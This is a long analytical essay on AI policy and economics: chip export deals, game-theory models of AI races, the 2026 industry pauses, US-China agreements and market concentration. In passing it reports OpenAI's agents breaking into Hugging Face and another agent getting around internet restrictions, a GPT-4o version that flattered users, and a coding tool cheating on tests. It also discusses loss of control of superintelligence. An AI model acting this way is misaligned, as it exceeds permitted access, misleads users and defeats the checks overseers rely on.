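The administration agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. This gave the government a financial stake in sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds. The arrangement also fits badly with the idea that taxes should follow general rules, because the president negotiated the rate with individual companies.

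Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed exports of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing power. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a rule that followed in January told officials to review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule also capped exports to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips before export.

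The government also replaced the revenue share with a 25% tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The detour was probably meant to make the charge legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports.

The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was still very capable. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the same generation, Hopper. The administration argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

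Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. If the tariff applied to all of these sales, it would have raised about $600 million, or roughly 0.01% of a year's federal receipts. That is too little to explain the policy convincingly, though the money may have helped Trump present the policy as a good deal. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the approval as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump.

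Beijing did more than Washington to limit the sales. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government wanted companies to buy domestic chips. This partly supports Huang's argument, because Chinese officials evidently thought American chips would hold back their own industry. But it doesn't show that the security risk was small. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports that leading Chinese AI companies had also found ways to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, although the United States bans the export of those chips to China.

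On 16 November the administration banned the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, but gave no reason.

Nvidia's success with the licences fits Olson's theory well. One company had a large, obvious stake, while the possible harm to security was spread across the whole country. But the success depended heavily on one man's access to the president, and it brought in little revenue because another government had different interests. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, many times what it had earned from licensed sales. A government captured by Nvidia would hardly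 have imposed those rules, although the company said it had enough other customers to make up for the loss.

### When companies ask for rules

Some frontier developers have asked for regulation of their own products. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

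Executives may simply be worried. A company that fears an accident but would fall behind if it slowed down alone has good reason to want rules that bind its rivals too. Anthropic has also backed its position with about $40 million for Public First Action.

Rules can be profitable for large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, and all the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Stigler would expect the large company to support the rule because it keeps the start-up out.

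SB 53 fits this explanation badly, because its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic may still have benefited, since it already published a safety policy and the law made less careful competitors do the same. Self-interest more easily explains why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for restrictions on Chinese models, since those restrictions would burden only their rivals.

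OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge because a national law could be stricter than any state law, or it could replace state laws with something weaker. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies this as a central dispute between the AI super PACs. A company that wanted only protection from state laws would have good reason to call its proposal a safety measure. Its support would be more convincing if it also accepted a national law that let states pass stricter laws.

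In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people can support the same rule for moral or selfish reasons. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists were not wrong just because bootleggers profited, so asking what a rule would do is more useful than asking why a company supports it.

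California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models as safe. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. An executive could support the bill because outside experts would check the models more thoroughly than courts can, or because it would make accidents cheaper for the company. How rigorous the checks were would depend largely on who chose and paid the certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

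## Why rivals race, and when they can agree to slow down

Frontier developers that ask for stricter rules have kept training the models that worry them. They may want everyone to slow down but think that slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead. Governments can face the same problem. Whether rivals can agree to slow down depends mainly on how the benefit of being first compares with the danger of rushing, and on how quickly each side would notice if the other cheated.

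### Why both sides speed up

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a choice that two countries make once, at the same time. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risks. One of them is certain to get there first. The first country receives A, which includes new markets and military advantage, and the second receives B for using the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers accidents, misuse and a greater danger of war.

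Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 30% and c is 10. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in the RAND model it arises whenever

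(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, ignoring the danger. Here, accelerating raises its chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the gain is 16.

If c is 20 instead, a country that accelerates against a slow rival gets only 56, less than the 60 it gets when both go slowly, so neither wants to speed up first. But a fast race is also stable. A country whose rival accelerates faces the full danger whatever it does, so it gets 40 by accelerating too and only 24 by holding back. This is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does.

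The countries then need to trust each other. A country gains 4 by going slowly if its rival does the same and loses 16 if its rival accelerates, so it should go slowly only if it is at least 80% confident of the rival's restraint. The confidence it needs is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c, so if c were 40, 40% would be enough. Inspections can provide some of that confidence, but they can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country would accelerate even if it were sure that its rival was going slowly.

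The fast race is stable at any level of danger only because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the first country to accelerate adds 10 to everyone's costs and the second adds another 20. A country with a fast rival would then get 34 by going slowly and 30 by racing. Each country would want to be the only one racing, as in the game of chicken, and might announce enormous investments early to persuade the other to give up. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they list the fixed c among the assumptions that future work could change.

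Governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts c at 10 and the other at 20, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second will accelerate because it knows this. One government that takes the risks lightly is therefore enough to start a race. The race matters less if latecomers can copy the leader cheaply. Open-weight models, for example, raise B and so reduce the reward for coming first.

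### Closeness, hostility and information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. It allows for more than two teams, and each chooses how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. If the winner's level of precautions is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, it avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team would dislike a rival's safe success. When e is 0, the team would be as happy with that outcome as with winning safely itself, and when e is 1, it would find the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

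The logic is easiest to follow with two teams that know each other's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to cut its own precautions to s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. It will not bother as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the most careful the leader can afford to be is

s = Δ/e

with a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

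| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |

A close race between enemies is therefore the most dangerous kind. Adding teams can increase the danger because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams, but only 1/6 when there are five.

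Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. If two teams know they are almost level, either can win by cutting its precautions slightly, and the other can respond in the same way until neither has any left. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't be sure that the same cut would help. AI companies know roughly where they stand, since they publish benchmark scores with almost every new model.

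In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of information. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may act on a mistake. She argues that a faster but more open race could be safer if states tracked computing power, audited hardware and monitored data centres' energy use. A state that knows it is narrowly ahead may be less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to skip a safety test, so the two arguments address different dangers. Kreps's proposal also combines speed with openness, but rivalry tends to discourage openness, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's review showed.

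In the 2016 model, teams cannot make agreements or react to each other over time. Abraham and colleagues add that the model leaves out the incentives behind teams' investment decisions. It therefore explains why racing teams are careless better than it explains why they race.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) are reasons not to race. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument.

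If the assumptions are true, a rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the system's advantage could be decisive only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Whoever did control it could overpower the courts and legislature at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. This trust dilemma is the same as the coordination game in the RAND model.

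The argument is strongest if the danger grows faster than the prize. If c were 160, ten times the gain from accelerating alone, a country would need to be only 10% confident that its rival would hold back. But a decisive military advantage would also make the prize much larger, and a government that expected the loser to become a vassal would put B far below zero. If the prize and the danger both became ten times larger, the two countries would need as much trust as before. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they cannot establish which grows faster.

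Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that superintelligence would be decisive and that racing to it is safe. It is less relevant to a government that only wants a general lead in technology. They describe this as the dominant view in American politics when they wrote, and say that such a government need not race to superintelligence. But in practice the same companies and data centres serve both goals, and a Chinese official would have trouble telling which goal the United States was pursuing.

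Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rival might not attack if it still believed it could win the race. China may be in that position today. But Armstrong and his co-authors expect competitors to take the fewest precautions when a race is close, so keeping it close could reduce the danger of war while increasing the danger of an accident.

### How repetition helps

Real rivals do not choose once. They can watch each other and stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Suppose that two rivals each receive 3 in every round of mutual restraint and 1 in every round of mutual racing, while a rival that cheats on a restrained partner receives 5 once. After that, both race forever. With a discount factor δ, restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so restraint holds if

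δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating only 14. But if each round has a 50% chance of ending the race for good, the effective discount factor halves to 0.45. Restraint is then worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so the agreement fails. It would also fail if both sides knew which round was the last. Neither could punish cheating in that round, so both would cheat. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the beginning.

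Abraham and colleagues extend their own model in a similar way. AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p, and a country that accelerates secretly gets one round's head start before its rival joins in. If we ignore the profits from weaker AI along the way, restraint holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The original numbers made a race inevitable when the countries chose only once. With the same numbers over repeated rounds, restraint lasts unless the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is above 62.5%. Restraint is easier to sustain here because a country that cheats no longer gains immediately. It benefits only if AGI arrives during its head start, but it faces the added danger whether or not it does.

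The result depends heavily on quick detection. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that can cheat for only one round has an expected gain of 1.6, against a danger of 10. If it can hide its acceleration for ten rounds, it has a 65% chance of reaching AGI before its rival reacts, and the expected gain rises to 10.4, which makes cheating worthwhile. An agreement could therefore survive small violations that inspectors notice within weeks but collapse over a secret project that lasts for years.

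Profits earned before AGI arrives could also help rivals agree to slow down. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is a distant prospect, two rivals can agree to go slowly if both would earn more that way than by racing each other. That is plausible for companies whose spending on construction has made their cash flow negative. But a company that broke the agreement and released a better product could take its rivals' customers, so each would still have some reason to cheat.

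Repeated interaction makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation produces the most growth but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse in this model, as do destabilising new weapons and the chance of a preemptive strike. Root finds that the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could eventually make cooperation attractive.

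### Do developers cut corners?

The models assume that hurrying makes AI more dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes companies less careful. He points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

Companies had also shortened their testing. Their published reports on new models typically described a few days or weeks of outside testing. Two years earlier, they had sometimes held a model back for many months, as OpenAI did when it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Brundage accepts that companies may have become better at testing, but argues that they should then have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version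 of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems.

He makes a similar argument about security. Researchers at RAND judged in 2024 that frontier developers were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Anyone who stole a model could run it without the owner's safeguards.

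The clauses in the safety policies are the best of this evidence, because in them the companies explicitly link their own conduct to their rivals'. The product faults are weaker evidence, because more capable systems with more users will reveal more faults even if their makers are as careful as before. Organisations without close competitors also cut corners. NASA, which no rival was about to overtake, launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold.

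Competition can also coexist with very high safety standards. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but regulators set minimum standards for all of them and investigate accidents publicly. An airline would have to break the law to gain an advantage by skipping inspections. Brundage wants something similar for AI, with common standards, independent checks and incentives for companies and countries to take part. He thinks the cost would be trivial compared with what companies are spending on AI.

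### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Cold War arms treaties worked partly because missiles are easy to recognise. Satellites could count silos, and inspectors who visited a missile base learned little about the rest of the Soviet economy. But a satellite photograph of an AI data centre doesn't show what the computers are doing, and inspectors who went inside to find out would see secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect those secrets, and say that these two problems put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

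Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The evidence so far mostly favours Vaynman and Volpe. Anthropic sells its Claude models and also uses them to build their successors, and American forces have used Claude in military operations. But the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors might therefore be able to verify a limit on the size of training runs even if they could not verify what a model was for.

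Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel instead of a universal treaty, and companies would have commercial reasons to join it. Governments might pay more for systems that met the cartel's standard, help with the cost of compliance and keep other suppliers out of profitable markets. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Nuclear exporters then formed a comparable group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed on conditions for selling sensitive equipment.

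An agreement among a few suppliers is easier to organise than a universal treaty, and the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power. However, software is much easier to copy than a reactor. Anyone with an open-weight model can modify it, and perhaps remove whatever marked it as civilian. Stigler would also expect leading companies to want a club that lets them decide who may sell to governments. Most importantly, labelling military systems could prevent one side from mistaking a civilian project for a weapon, but it would not slow anyone down, because both sides could still race to build better civilian and military systems.

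### What developers did in 2026

In August 2026 the race between AI companies appeared to pause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but the idea of "pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter, was already circulating.

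OpenAI had recently found that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. It said on 18 August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with outside tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

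On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slowing down. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

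These endorsements are weak evidence that the companies would slow down. In the RAND model, a country prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, so it would praise restraint in either. The difference would show only in whether it also slowed down once others had, and the September statements included no such test. Coordinating the pace is also legally awkward, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Huamani and Chan identify competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles.

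UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees as well. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

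Even a six-week delay matters at the current pace. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If that rate still holds, six weeks of progress now would have taken about eleven weeks before. The company will lose less than that because its smaller research projects are continuing. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

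A company may have reason to slow down alone, even though the RAND model implies that it should not. The model allows only two speeds, but a company could choose a short delay. Suppose a six-week delay reduced its chance of coming first from 50% to 48%. With the prizes used earlier, this would lower its expected payoff by only 1.6, which could well be worthwhile for a safer AI system. The model also assumes that everyone shares the danger equally, whereas a company suffers most from its own accidents. OpenAI's agents embarrassed the company and led to a Senate investigation. These reasons suggest that companies acting alone will take short pauses, especially after accidents, but won't give up the lead to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others.

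Amodei seems to agree that voluntary measures are insufficient, because he asked Congress in his November essay for a law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before release. A regulator could block a model that was too dangerous, and independent assessors would have the same access as employees. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

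In early December these were still proposals. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic's data had shown that outside evaluation is possible, but the review was temporary and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House in September covered internal controls and auditors but did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

In the RAND model, governments choose the pace and companies follow, but in 2026 American companies asked to slow down and their government objected. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he meant it, an agreement among American companies would not be enough, because he would also have to believe that China was slowing down.

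### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both promised another exchange by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

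Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful because, in the RAND model, two governments that disagree about the danger will race even if one of them would rather not, and comparing test results is one of the few ways to bring their estimates closer together. But comparing results could also reveal how capable each side's models are, and in the 2016 model that information made teams less careful.

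Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account, in the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is less specific. It says Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions in that passage.

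A rule that humans must approve attacks could reduce the danger of what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. The incident channel could also help, although Brundage warned that hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare for a flash war in advance. But compliance with the approval rule would be very hard to verify, because the same drone software can work with or without a person approving each strike, and an army could drop the approval step on the first day of a war.

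Neither the channel nor the rule on military decisions limits how fast either country develops AI. It is unclear whether officials have exchanged any testing methods. The agreements are still worth having, because they may prevent an accidental war and give the two sides practice in keeping small promises.

Meanwhile, both governments kept competing. Three days before the summit, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The day after the summit, Trump said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the RAND model's terms, he was saying that A is far larger than B, the belief most likely to keep both countries racing.

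Chip restrictions may lengthen America's lead, and in the 2016 model a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But the restrictions also give China a reason to see the United States as an enemy. In that model, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, so restrictions that doubled both would not improve safety.

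## Competition and predation among AI companies

AI companies compete for customers and investors, while governments compete mainly for security. Rivalry between companies usually benefits customers, but it can end in monopoly if one company gets far enough ahead, or in collusion if the remaining companies find that competing is no longer profitable. At the end of 2026, a handful of developers are competing hard to build the best models, and Nvidia sells most of the chips those models run on.

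### How rivals can use up a prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which rivals spend money to win a single prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. This is Hirshleifer's formula with m at 1, except that the prize stays the same size however much the rivals spend. Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize worth V and each spends x. An extra dollar from one of them raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). It keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which gives x = (n − 1)V/n². Together the companies therefore spend

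(n − 1)V / n

With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Five competing companies together spend 80% of the value of the prize, even though each company's spending makes sense given what the others spend. If they overestimate the prize, they can spend more than it is worth. Five companies that expected a prize of $2 trillion would spend $1.6 trillion, and they would together lose $600 billion if it turned out to be worth $1 trillion.

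A company that falls behind in AI still owns data centres that others will pay to use, whereas the losers of Tullock's contest have nothing to show for their money. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, an open-source AI start-up, agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, $150 million a month for chips in one of its data centres. Anthropic and Google had already made similar agreements. This difference makes it hard to infer the size of the prize in AI from what companies invest. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $730 billion in 2026. In Tullock's contest, four equal rivals would spend three quarters of the prize, so that investment would imply a prize of just under $1 trillion.

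Such rentals reduce the loss on each dollar spent, but they also encourage companies to spend more. If two rivals for a prize of 100 could always recover half their spending, they would spend 100 instead of 50 and still lose 50. The size of the boom is therefore no guide to how much of it is waste, which depends on what the data centres earn once they are running. They will earn much less if demand is lower than expected.

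### What favours a few large companies

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A model that cost $5 billion to train works out to $500 per user with ten million users, but $50 with a hundred million. A company with more users can therefore charge less and still make a profit. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend what a leading model requires, and three of them have had little success despite the spending.

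Developers also have to book computing power years before they know how much they will need. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally that puts Anthropic's agreements for the next decade at up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. Very few start-ups could make similar commitments. Even Anthropic depends on its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If chips ran short, each would have to choose between supplying Anthropic and supplying its own models.

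AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and progresses at 1.9 times the old rate, as METR found for Anthropic's models. A rival that stays at the old rate will be almost 14 months behind after a year. But if the rival speeds up just as much, it will reach the leader's starting point in about seven weeks. The effect on the market therefore depends on whether several companies have AI that is good at research, and at present they do.

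Anthropic seems to take the danger of falling behind seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator TheZvi reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will lose to rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* doubts that the first company to succeed would stay ahead, because others could follow within a month or two, hire its staff and perhaps find better methods. That argument is more convincing while companies release their best models soon after building them, because rivals would have less to learn from a company that kept its best model for its own research.

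Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes much more extreme concentration. In his scenario, governments that badly want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies then absorb large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and accepts that it depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the leading models.

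### How open the market is

So far, competitors have quickly caught up with the leading AI company. On LMArena, which ranks models by users' blind votes, xAI led in February 2025, Google in March, OpenAI in August and Google again by November. Mint describes similarly regular changes of leader in late 2026.

Open-weight models have also stayed close to the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. American companies build products on them. For example, one of the coding tool Cursor's own models is based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Two committees of the US House of Representatives attributed the spread of such models to their low cost, flexibility and near-leading performance. The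 same committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, so political decisions could remove some of this competition.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. In Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman cites an analysis in which the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40, or about 70% a year. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, repeats a much larger estimate from Epoch AI, that prices fell by a median of 50 times a year, and by nine to 900 times depending on the task. His own example is a 300-fold fall over three years in the cost of answering PhD-level science questions as well as GPT-4 did. That is only about sevenfold a year, so the fiftyfold figure is a poor guide to what a typical customer has saved.

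Prices haven't fallen like this for customers who want current models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares the models OpenAI is retiring with the replacements it recommends. GPT-5's replacement costs $2 per million tokens of input, up from $1.25, while output stays at $10 per million. For users of GPT-5 mini, input will rise from $0.25 to $1 and output from $2 to $5, unless they choose a weaker model. The replacements are better models, but customers don't have the option of keeping the old ones at the old price.

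Revenue is concentrated in a few companies, though their shares can change quickly. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, and they consider a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. These three companies alone bring it to 2,770. But OpenAI, the early leader, had a 50% share only two years before.

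### How much being best is worth

In *Who'll win AI race?* (Harvard Gazette, September 2026), Furman argues that the best model may matter to fewer and fewer users. He compares AI with a car that goes faster every year. Racing drivers care whether it can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but other people would be happy with 100. Cybersecurity and some advanced research would still need the best model, while most of the economy could use something much cheaper. He also points out that people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT.

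If he is right, the winner will earn much less than investors expect. Furman says that the companies' valuations and capital spending are consistent with firms trying to take most of the market. So far, he sees large effects of AI on demand, as companies build data centres, but not on productivity. If the productivity gains never come, or competition keeps prices too low for the companies to profit from them, he expects share prices to fall and credit markets to run into trouble.

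Anthropic's sales are partly evidence against Furman's view that few customers need the best model. Its revenue grew by about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. TheZvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', although summer holidays may also have contributed. If Furman were right, Anthropic's ranking should have mattered less. But much of its revenue comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, and programmers may be among the few who need the best model, like the racing drivers in Furman's comparison.

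The comparison also assumes that a better model only does the same job faster. But a model that can finish a week-long project can do work that a model limited to an hour's work can't, so each advance may create new customers for the best models even as older uses move to cheaper ones. OpenAI charges twenty times as much for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6 Luna, its recommended replacement for GPT-5 nano. Data on how much spending customers move between the two would be better evidence than either side has now.

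Switching between AI suppliers may also become harder. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that AI companies are trying to escape low prices by locking in their business customers. Sellers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is expensive for customers to leave. If a bank could save $2 million a year with a cheaper AI supplier but had to spend $6 million rebuilding its systems, it would need three years to recover the cost. Its current supplier could therefore raise prices somewhat without losing the bank's business. Mint reports that Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside other companies. This will help customers use AI well but could also make leaving harder.

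Monopoly could therefore follow competition. Companies would sell cheaply while customers were choosing a supplier, then charge more once switching became expensive. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition between model developers will stay intense and that most of the gains will go to hardware suppliers and businesses that use the models. This prediction fits the present market better, but customers have not had much time to become dependent on a supplier.

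### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can improve its own model by asking a rival's model many questions and training on the answers, a technique called distillation. Most developers forbid this in their terms of service. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and called the practice an industry standard. Moon (2026) notes in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing the same. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

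Musk's testimony establishes that xAI engaged in the practice, while the accusations against the Chinese companies rest on the accusers' own data. If Anthropic is right about the accounts, its rivals used fraud, and their conduct was predatory. Openly buying answers and then breaking the contract is less clearly predatory, because the seller was paid.

The accusers also trained their models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse keeping pirated copies.

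Distillation makes good models cheaper, which helps customers now but could hurt them later if it discourages investment. A company that expects to earn $8 billion from a model will spend $5 billion to train it, but not if it expects copies to reduce those earnings to $4 billion.

### Cutting off a rival

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice the contract permitted.

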